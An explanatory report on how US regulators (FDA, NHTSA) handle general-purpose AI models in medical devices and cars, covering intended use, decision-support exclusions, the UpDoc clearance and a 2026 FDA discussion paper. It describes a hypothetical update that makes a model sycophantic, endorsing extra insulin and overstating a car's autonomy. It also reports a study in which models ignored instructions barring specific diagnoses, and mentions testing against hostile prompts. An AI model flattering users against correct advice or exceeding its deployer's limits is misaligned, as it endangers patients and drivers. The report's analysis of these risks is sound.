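# General-purpose AI models inside medical devices and cars: who validates their behaviour

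## From general-purpose model to regulated product

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained broadly enough to serve many tasks. A handful of companies train the most capable ones, and many others build them into their own products, including medical software and cars. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees motor vehicle safety. Each is a domain regulator, responsible for one kind of product, and deals chiefly with the company that sells it. But much of the product's behaviour comes from a model that another company trained and can keep changing. Regulators and industry have not yet settled who must show that this behaviour is safe, or with what evidence.

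According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, developers of general-purpose models (which the FDA calls "foundation models") typically do not create them for an individual product or intend them as medical devices, and the firms that adapt them are usually separate companies. One model could support both a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the resulting report.

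### What the product maker adds

The simplest addition is a set of written instructions that the product's software places before every conversation. These might limit the model to discussing diabetes, forbid it to mention a dose without a recent glucose reading, and require it to send anyone who reports confusion to emergency care. With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents that the maker has chosen, such as drug labels or an owner's manual, when a user asks a question, and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a dose calculator or the car's climate control. The model generates a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out. Filters check the model's input and output and block text that breaks a rule. Unlike these additions, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that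 determine its output, by continuing its training on examples that the maker supplies.

The maker may also choose settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. The FDA lists built-in prompts, these settings and fine-tuning steps among the design details its reviewers may need. But the effect of instructions and documents still depends on the underlying model. The model may not fully follow an instruction, and the same instruction can have a different effect on the next version.

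A product built on a general-purpose model involves four parties. The model developer trains the model and usually controls its updates. The product maker builds the model into a device or vehicle and sells it under its own name. The FDA calls this company the manufacturer or sponsor. UpDoc, which uses AI agents to follow up with patients between visits, is one example. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or fleet operator that puts the product into use, and the user is the patient, clinician, driver or passenger who interacts with it. One company can fill several roles. For example, a robotaxi firm may build its own driving system and also run the fleet.

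American device law places most of the responsibility on the product maker. The FDA's quality rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), binds manufacturers of finished devices. It counts software as a possible device component, but it does not apply to companies that make only components and merely encourages them to consider its provisions. A developer that only supplies a model therefore appears to fall outside the rule. In an older policy on bought-in software, which it repeats in its briefing paper, the FDA states that the device maker gives up control over the software's life cycle but is still responsible for the device's safe and effective performance.

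The deployer's share of the responsibility is less clear. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, though in Owens's experience this does not always happen. Owens also said that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Large academic centres do much of this checking themselves.

### Three arrangements

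Where the maker puts the model determines how much the product depends on it. In what can be called the interface arrangement, the model handles the conversation while fixed software makes the decision. A patient describes the morning's blood sugar in ordinary speech, the model extracts the number, and a conventional program looks up the dose. A car's voice assistant that turns "I'm freezing" into a command to the heater works the same way. Carmakers already put general-purpose models in the cabin, as Tesla has done with the Grok chatbot. The fixed software is easy to test, but it depends on the model for its input. A correct dosing table gives a wrong dose if the model passes it yesterday's reading.

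In the direct-output arrangement, the model's words are the medical advice, or its output is the path the car follows. No further step, except perhaps a human reading it, comes between the output and its effect. Limbic, a company in an FDA pilot programme, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, so the agent's words are the treatment.

The boundary between these arrangements can shift during use. The FDA gives the example of a product that summarises a patient's visit: if the model invents content, the summary may contain a diagnosis that the clinician never raised. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices proposes a continuous scale from giving information, through directing action, to taking action, considered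 alongside the severity of harm if the output is wrong. A reply can become more directive as it grows more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", and telling the patient to consult a doctor may not change that.

Unmediated use, in which a person asks a general chatbot about a lump, a drug or a panic attack, involves no product maker. No one has narrowed the model to medical use or tested it for that use, and MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots. An expert told an FDA advisory committee about a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using one for mental health.

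### Verification, validation and alignment

Engineers and regulators distinguish two kinds of evidence about a product. Verification means showing that the product meets its written specification. If an insulin app's specification sets a maximum dose, testers can feed the app thousands of cases and check that it never displays a higher dose. If a driving system must begin braking within half a second of detecting a pedestrian, engineers can measure the delay on a track.

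Validation means showing with evidence that the finished product does what its users need in real use. The insulin app might meet its specification and still fail validation because patients misreport their readings or misunderstand the reply. A driving system might brake on time on a test track but fail to detect a child in a raincoat at dusk. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in an international engineering vocabulary, describes it as confidence that engineers built the correct system for its intended application. For cars, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* covers both verification and validation of systems that drive without continuous human supervision.

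The exact definition of validation matters more for generative models than it did for older software, because a generative model may meet a requirement on one run and miss it on the next. The FDA's earlier quality rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), defined validation as objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use "can be consistently fulfilled". The current rule takes its definition from the standard ISO 9000, which omits "consistently", the part of the earlier definition that is hard for such a model to meet. The term can also cause confusion because machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for a step in tuning a model during training. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks companies to avoid that usage in their applications.

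An alignment property is a general disposition of a model, such as honesty, resistance to flattering its user, or staying within its instructions, as opposed to skill at one task. Suppose a patient insists that the recommended insulin dose is too low and grows angry. A model that resists flattery keeps giving the correct advice. Or suppose a driver asks whether the car can steer itself on a certain road. An honest model that lacks the information responds that it cannot tell, instead of guessing confidently. The device or car maker can specify the right behaviour for either case and verify it. But the disposition comes largely from the developer's training, and it affects many conversations that no specification covers.

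### Why these models strain product regulation

Conventional device software accepts a limited range of inputs and returns a predictable output, so a maker can test a representative sample and infer how the software will handle the rest. That inference is less reliable when the input is open conversation. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as acknowledging that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to sample in practice.

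A generative model's outputs also vary. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually samples from them, so the same question can produce different answers, and slight rephrasing can change the answer further. A test therefore estimates a failure rate. If each conversation independently has probability p of including a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent when n is roughly 3/p. To support the claim that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 includes a harmful reply, a maker needs about 30,000 test conversations with none, and they must resemble those of real users.

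An update puts that evidence in doubt because the new version may fail at a different rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes the same problem in cars, where frequent updates make crash-free miles a less reliable measure of safety because the new software may perform differently from the software that drove those miles.

A third-party developer controls the model, and the product maker may see little of its training or the developer's own evaluations. Hall Render notes that the developer's choices can influence when the model refuses a request, how it formats its output and which version runs. Many makers reach the model over a network, on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and a change there can alter the finished product even if the maker's code stays the same. The FDA has asked for comment on how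 device makers could detect such updates, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contract terms and technical controls as possible methods.

Existing rules depend on the maker knowing when its product has changed. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that under the FDA's quality rule, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device may change continuously or drift in performance without any discrete modification. The older terms "locked" and "unlocked" also fit generative models poorly. The FDA defines a locked model as one that does not change with use and gives the same output each time it receives the same input. A generative model with frozen weights does not change with use, but at most settings it can give different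 outputs for the same input.

### Two American systems

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and reviews many of them before they can be sold. High-risk devices need premarket approval. A device of low to moderate risk can go through 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA decides whether it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, or through the De Novo route if no such device exists. The lowest-risk devices generally skip review. Under the ideas in the August 2026 paper, a non-binding request for comment, the maker would test the finished device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. Lenz considers this essentially verification and validation under new names. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none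 yet that was generative.

NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they are sold. It writes safety standards, and under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* the manufacturer certifies, on a label fixed to each vehicle, that the vehicle meets them. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. The agency also runs its own compliance tests, but NHTSA (2020) holds that a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if the agency's test procedures cannot be run on it. NHTSA's main powers apply after sale, through recalls and through investigations, which according to the Congressional Research Service generally take 4 to 18 months. Most of the standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts, and they are written for vehicles with a human driver. No standard method exists for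 judging the safety of systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, or of those that need no driver within set conditions. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, but according to the Unified Agenda, the federal list of planned rules, NHTSA is still preparing to ask the public how to assess their performance.

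### One model, two products

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells two companies access to the same version of its model. One makes an insulin adviser, an app for adults with diabetes. The model talks with the patient and extracts the glucose readings, a fixed table sets the dose, and the model then explains the dose and answers questions in its own words. The other company is a carmaker that uses the model as a voice assistant to adjust the heating, find charging stations and answer questions about the car, including what the driver-assistance system can do. Both companies test their products with this version before putting them on sale.

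Some months later the developer replaces the model on its servers with an update that scores higher on general tests. Most people find the new version more pleasant to talk to, but it is also a little more inclined to agree with them. When a patient argued that the dose was too small, the old version repeated the figure from the table and suggested calling the clinic, whereas the new one sometimes says that a few extra units would be reasonable. When a driver says the car can surely manage the motorway alone, the assistant now sometimes agrees, although the system needs constant supervision. The dosing table and the steering software have not changed. The insulin company's test results are for the old version, and the standards to which the carmaker certified its cars do not cover what the assistant tells the driver.

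## When a chatbot counts as a medical device or as vehicle equipment

The FDA can demand evidence about the insulin adviser only if the app is a medical device. NHTSA can seek a recall over the car's voice assistant only if the assistant is part of a motor vehicle or counts as motor vehicle equipment. Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, and whether car software falls under NHTSA's authority depends mainly on where it is installed.

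### Intended use

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component or accessory, that is "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. The definition also includes articles meant to affect the body's structure or functions, but excludes those that work chiefly through chemical action, which are drugs. Software alone can meet this definition.

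Intended use is the purpose a maker gives its product, by words or design. The obvious evidence is labels and advertisements. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by two student authors at Harvard, points out that the FDA may also draw on any "other relevant source", including the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the maker's knowledge of how customers actually use it. A disclaimer alone therefore does not determine intended use. However, since 2021 the FDA's regulation on intended use has provided that when health professionals use a lawfully marketed device for an unapproved purpose, the maker's knowledge of this is not enough by itself to show intent. This rule does not cover an unreviewed chatbot that patients use, but it suggests that the agency would want more evidence than usage figures.

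When a product has several functions, the FDA considers each one separately. If even one is a device function, the product falls under FDA oversight, and the agency reviews that function, taking into account how the others affect it.

### The software that Congress excluded

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o), which removes five kinds of software function from the device definition. They are administrative support such as billing and scheduling, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, storage and display of medical data, and some decision support for clinicians. The exclusions for records and data do not cover software that interprets the information to diagnose or treat. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the lifestyle exclusion covers only functions unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation,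 prevention or treatment of a disease.

Decision support has the most elaborate test. A function escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A single glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable input, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.
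2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that makes such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA considers that urgent decisions leave too little time for this, partly because people under time pressure lean more heavily on automated suggestions.

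If the health secretary finds that an excluded function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the secretary can bring it back under the law by issuing a formal order after public comment.

The insulin adviser clearly counts as a medical device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from a diabetic patient's carbohydrate intake, glucose reading and expected activity. The adviser's user is a patient and the decision is urgent, so it fails two of the four criteria for non-device software.

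### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on decision support and its guidance on general wellness products. It reissued the decision-support document on 29 January with a minor correction. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but companies plan by it. Critics of the previous decision-support guidance, issued in 2022, thought it imposed conditions that the statute did not contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). These critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee.

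The main change concerns software that gives a doctor one answer instead of a list, which the 2022 text classed as a device. The new text drops that statement. Where only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria, the FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change substantive but a bit confusing, because under both versions a function fails the test if it provides a specific diagnostic or treatment output. Most likely, single-answer software is still legally a device and the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements, a choice it could reverse without Congress.

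The guidance's worked examples, none of which is a chatbot, show how narrow the permission is. Software may recommend a single antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions, but it becomes a focus of FDA oversight if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. It may estimate a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but not the risk over the next 24 hours.

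The wellness guidance loosened the rules for wearables. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), enforcement discretion now expressly covers noninvasive products that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose if, among other conditions, the figures are used only for wellness and do not replace an authorised device. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes this as a step back from a warning letter the agency sent the wearables maker WHOOP in July 2025 over its blood pressure feature. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. Yet the decision-support guidance of 29 January still lists an international document of the same title among the policies the agency intends to follow for patient-facing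 tools.

### The test applied to four products

A note-taking tool that drafts the record of a consultation has no diagnostic purpose if it only transcribes and arranges what doctor and patient said. The FDA counts patient summaries for clinicians among the functions that can fall outside the definition of a medical device. If the tool also proposes a diagnosis, the nearest official example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA would not regulate that software as long as a professional reviews and finalises the summary, but the software would be a device if it analysed the scan itself. By the same logic, a note-taker that inferred depression from the sound of a patient's voice would probably be a device too, since the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from a recorded cough as one. The classification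 depends on what the maker designed the tool to do, so a diagnosis that the model invents by mistake would not by itself make the tool a device.

A decision aid for doctors can stay outside the device definition if the doctor types in the history and the software returns options with their sources. It loses the exclusion if it accepts a photograph of a rash or warns of sepsis. A general-purpose model also makes independent review harder. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the data behind the algorithm, how the developer validated it and what clinical studies showed, in enough detail for doctors to judge whether the results apply to their patients. In one FDA example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because its maker does not disclose enough about the training and validation data. A maker that buys access to another company's model may not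 know those details. It could try to base each recommendation on retrieved guidelines that the doctor can read, but the displayed passage may not explain why the model made the recommendation.

The exclusion for decision support does not cover a symptom checker, because it talks to patients. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes Doctronic's "AI doctor" as discussing symptoms, suggesting diagnoses and sometimes referring users to a human physician by video. Under the statute, that looks like a device function, but the FDA does not enforce the law against every device. Its older policy on mobile medical apps extends enforcement discretion to software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. It is doubtful that an open conversation ending in one probable diagnosis still resembles a checklist. Doctronic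 also renews prescriptions under a Utah programme, and Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) attributes the agency's inaction on the company largely to the FDA not regulating the practice of medicine.

The hardest case is a general chatbot with a health section. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the new guidance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, upload photos and files, and ask about test results, appointments, diet and exercise. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

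None of the exclusions fits ChatGPT Health well. The user is not a health professional. Advice on workouts may fall under the healthy-lifestyle exclusion, but explaining a patient's abnormal blood test concerns disease, and the exclusion for displaying data does not cover interpreting it. ChatGPT Health is therefore outside the definition only if OpenAI's stated purpose is accepted. The Petrie-Flom Center analysis argues that it should not be, because consumers will predictably use the product to avoid a doctor's visit, and a design without safeguards against this is evidence of intent. That goes rather far, since failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. OpenAI's account of its development work may be better evidence. More than 260 physicians gave feedback on outputs over 600,000 times. Their work shaped, among other things, how urgently the model encourages users to see a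 clinician, and judging urgency is close to triage.

The FDA has so far addressed this question in terms of enforcement. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that in a January 2026 television interview, then commissioner Marty Makary grouped ChatGPT with Google as "simply providing information" and said the agency would guard against major safety concerns but not step in over one inaccurate result. Those priorities leave open whether ChatGPT is legally a device. Makary had left the post by August, when the agency published its discussion paper on generative devices under acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas.

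In *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (2026), the trade journalist Mark McCarty suggests that use of ChatGPT Health by health professionals could bring OpenAI under FDA regulation. But the statute's decision-support exclusion applies only to software for professionals, so a literal reading leaves a product for patients more exposed to regulation.

### Whether instructions can keep a model outside the definition

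A product maker might try to keep its product outside the definition of a medical device by telling the model not to act like one. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this approach in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), using the May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They instructed each model to behave as a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, to support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and to give no specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. They then gave each model a request about preventive care, a request about an emergency, and a plea from a supposed intern who did not know what to do. They used five clinical settings and ran each scenario five times, for 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

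On preventive care, both models' final answers followed the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes briefly displayed a device-like answer before replacing it with a refusal. In emergencies, which included cardiac arrest, sepsis and opioid overdose, GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 responses and Llama-3 in 52 percent. The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 examples of device and non-device functions copied from the FDA's guidance, and the overall rates in emergencies did not change. After the intern's plea, GPT-4's rate fell from 80 percent with the short instructions to 68 percent with the examples, but Llama-3's rose from 36 to 76 percent, so the examples did not reliably help.

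Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to accept in full, because their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either. Any bystander should follow some of the advice, such as giving naloxone after an overdose, and a model would be worse if it withheld that advice to stay within its regulatory category. Other advice, such as starting intravenous antibiotics, is suitable only for a trained clinician.

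The two models are old, the samples are small, and the researchers tested only written instructions, without the filters or fine-tuning that a product maker could add. Newer models may comply more often. The outputs also did not make GPT-4 a device, because the legal test concerns the maker's intent. The 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, described the outputs as a violation of FDA requirements, but the published abstract omits that phrase. The emergency answers would still fail under the January 2026 revision, because urgent decisions do not meet the requirement of independent review. The practical lesson for product makers is that a written instruction is weak evidence that a product will stay within the purpose on its label.

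### Motor vehicle equipment

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, usually called the Safety Act and now part of the U.S. Code, defines motor vehicle equipment to include any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured. The term also covers similar parts sold as replacements or improvements, and anything sold as an accessory or addition to a vehicle. Other articles, such as motorcycle helmets, count if they are sold for road use with the apparent purpose of protecting people from accidents.

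The definition does not mention software, but in a September 2016 enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA said it regards software as motor vehicle equipment, including code, data and updates issued after sale. Software can count as equipment even if it does not steer or brake the car. In December 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 580,000 Teslas because a feature called Passenger Play let people play video games on the front touchscreen while the car was moving. Tesla then disabled the feature in moving cars.

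A built-in voice assistant falls under NHTSA's authority whatever its purpose, because it is a component of the car as manufactured. The Safety Act treats a defect in original equipment as a defect in the vehicle, so the carmaker has to run any recall even if another company trained the model. When the developer replaces that model over the network, the new version is arguably a part sold to replace or improve the original, and the 2016 bulletin supports that reading. Because the safety standards do not cover what the assistant tells the driver, NHTSA would have to show that the behaviour is a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety.

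The same model in an app on the driver's phone is not part of the car, so it would have to qualify as an accessory to count as vehicle equipment. In its interpretation letters, NHTSA asks whether a substantial portion of the product's expected uses relates to operating or maintaining a vehicle, and whether ordinary vehicle users buy it and are its main users. The agency infers expected use from advertising, labelling and what it knows of actual use, similar to the evidence for intended use in medicine. A general chatbot fails this test because people use it mostly for other things, even if a driver asks it while driving whether the car can steer itself. An app sold to drivers as a co-pilot would be more likely to qualify. When a small company, comma.ai, planned to sell a kit that would add automated steering to existing cars, NHTSA sent it a formal demand for safety information in October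 2016, and the company cancelled the product. The carmaker's software that displays phone apps on the car's own screen is equipment, but the status of the apps themselves is less certain.

### A rule based on purpose and a tool without one

*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes health applications built on general-purpose models that give guidance to clinicians and laypeople, make diagnoses and take clinical notes. Critics conclude that a law based on intended use cannot work for such models, because the developer names no medical purpose and the model still answers when a user supplies one in the middle of a conversation. According to Hall Render, the FDA counts unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of generative AI devices.

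*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the advocacy group Free the People, argues that the rule also rewards the wrong behaviour. The group, which wants lighter regulation, objects that a developer may release a chatbot that gives imperfect medical answers but takes on legal risk by deliberately improving them. That incentive exists in principle, but OpenAI did improve its health answers with the help of hundreds of physicians and announced it publicly, and in May 2026 the Petrie-Flom Center still described the product as unregulated. The greater danger may be that developers will improve their chatbots' medical answers while disclaiming any medical purpose.

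Defenders of the rule reply that it has never applied to general sources of medical knowledge. A textbook or a search engine can lead a reader to a wrong self-diagnosis, yet the FDA has not treated either as a device. In their view, a chatbot is a more convenient reference work, and regulating it would mean regulating information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes the narrower legal point that the FDA should not apply the word "device" to functions outside the statutory definition.

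The comparison works for general questions. Someone who asks what a high potassium level means gets roughly what a textbook would provide. The comparison is weaker once the chatbot has the person's records and replies about that person's potassium. The Petrie-Flom Center piece draws this contrast with the website WebMD. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the research literature, finds a similar shift from treating language models as something like health textbooks to treating them as tools that may influence clinical decisions. Section 520(o) also supports the distinction, because Congress excluded patient-specific recommendations from the definition of a device only where a professional receives them and can check their basis. That exclusion would have been unnecessary if personalised advice were just information.

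In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through ten medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with a source of their own choice. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. These chatbots were therefore about as useful as ordinary searching, which supports the comparison with search engines. But a device maker would have to show that patients can use its chatbot safely, and the gap between the two figures means that a model's knowledge is poor evidence of that.

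Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA could authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to one condition, or could assess the firm instead of each device. They concede that nobody knows the best way to test safety and effectiveness for such broad use.

The purpose-based rule still works in many cases. The company that sells the insulin adviser has given the model a medical purpose, and a disclaimer would not plausibly undo that. The rule is weakest when no product maker has narrowed the model to a particular use. If the insulin adviser refuses a patient a higher dose, the patient can ask the developer's own chatbot the same question. The same model may answer, but under current practice the FDA will have reviewed only the insulin adviser.

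## How the FDA evaluates a generative device before it is sold

The FDA has already reviewed a product like the insulin adviser, a prescription app called UpDoc that talks with adults with type 2 diabetes by voice or text and tells them how much insulin to take. The agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December (FDA, 2025, file number K253281). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative devices that describes far more extensive testing than the public record of UpDoc's review does.

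### The UpDoc clearance

A doctor enters a treatment plan in UpDoc's web portal. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the target range for blood glucose, and what the patient should do about high or low readings. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by typing, talking to the "UpDoc Agent", or using a connected glucose meter. Software in the cloud calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the public record of the review, divides this software into a Conversation Service, which is the agent, and a Clinical Service.

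UpDoc therefore uses the interface arrangement, in which fixed software makes the decision. The app likewise records whether a patient has a symptom but does not interpret it. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

To clear a device under 510(k), the FDA must find that it has the same intended use as an earlier device and that any new technology does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. UpDoc chose Hygieia's d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator, as the earlier device. Both products work from a doctor's instructions, and both fall under a regulation that the FDA wrote for lung function calculators. UpDoc listed voice and chat entry among the key differences, but the FDA still found the products substantially equivalent. It evidently did not think that a conversational agent,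 used in this way, raised a different kind of safety question.

In its summary, the FDA marks both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable", possibly because the office that handled the application specialises in laboratory diagnostics. UpDoc did test the software, and elsewhere in the summary the FDA accepts the company's verification and validation protocols, risk analysis, and usability studies with patients and doctors. But the agency cleared the app without a clinical study of whether patients who used it took the right doses. The summary gives no number of participants and no error rates, even for the step in which the agent turns speech into a glucose reading.

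The summary also does not mention a language model, or AI at all, so an outsider cannot learn from it which model generates the responses to patients or who trained that model. FDA reviewers may have seen more in the confidential application.

Along with the app, the FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists changes that the company may make later without a new application. The summary announces six categories of change but describes only five:

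- default values and clinical definitions, such as the maximum dose a doctor can set
- references to insulin products
- new dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting
- the look and language of the interface
- new ways of entering data

None of the five covers a new language model. Every change must pass all of the company's automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data from a new source, such as another brand of glucose monitor, must match manually entered values exactly. These rules suit conventional software well but are less suited to an agent that is starting to handle a new language, and the plan allows the company to add Spanish and Mandarin. The plan also provides for expert review and, depending on the risk, usability testing. Both would be more likely than a pass-or-fail software test to show whether Mandarin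 speakers understand the app.

UpDoc claims to be the first company with a cleared generative device. Months after the clearance, however, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that no authorised device was yet generative. An earlier MedTech Dive brief reported only that most authorised AI devices lack generative AI. The FDA's discussion paper, as quoted by Eglovitch, defines generative AI as AI that produces "derived synthetic content" such as text or audio. An agent that composes its own replies would meet that definition, but one that recognises speech and reads out prepared sentences might not.

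*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes UpDoc as a cleared language-model product with "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". The company and the spokesperson could both be right if the spokesperson counted only devices whose medical output comes from a generative model. In that case, UpDoc may be the first cleared device with a generative interface, and the FDA has not yet cleared a device in which the model itself generates the medical advice.

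Covington says formal FDA policy on generative devices could take months or years, and notes that the agency cleared its first PCCPs as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Until there is guidance, companies will probably read the UpDoc summary as a sign that a product can reach the market without a clinical study if the model does not control the dose.

### The discussion paper and its two axes

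The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, contains 26 questions, on which the agency took comments until 19 October. It is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the document does not set out even proposed expectations for evidence and leaves open whether existing law permits the approaches it discusses. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit within existing processes, while those about monitoring after sale may need new legal powers.

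The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. The first is the scale described earlier, which runs from giving information through directing action to taking action. Here the FDA also separates action under a clinician's supervision from action by the software alone. The second axis is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes combine. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or on how to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin, ranks high even though the software takes no action itself. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke, because a mistaken stroke treatment can kill.

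The FDA is considering a higher position on the grid for functions that patients use, because patients may not recognise a wrong answer. It also asks about tools that generalists use in place of specialists. Hall Render adds measurement and laboratory functions, whose results even a clinician may be unable to check. The FDA would also judge a conversation by the course it could realistically take, since a chat that opens with general information may end in an instruction. For advice about when to seek care, the FDA counts as errors both missed emergencies, which delay treatment, and needless referrals, which cause anxiety and expense and lead people to ignore the device.

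Lenz compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right. Harm is more likely when software acts alone, because people have less chance to catch its errors. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software errs, which makers can find out only by testing. Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each region of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device.

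### What the maker would test

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based", by analogy with the training of doctors. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every case the doctor will meet, so they test a range of skills and then rely on supervised practice. For a generative device, benchmarking replaces the examination, and the maker runs the device through large sets of prepared tests without patients. Clinical confirmation, which takes place in real or realistic conditions, replaces supervised practice.

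In both stages the maker would test "the final user-facing device", with its instructions, documents and filters in place, rather than the general-purpose model alone. A model developer's high score on a medical examination would therefore not count as evidence that the finished device works. The developer could submit a device master file, a confidential file about the model, to the FDA, but this would not replace the maker's own tests.

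The FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The table is based on Innolitics's account.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device sends the user for help as a case worsens; false reassurance; needless alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and gradual drift; needless refusals also count as failures |
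| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information; deferring to a clinician when appropriate |
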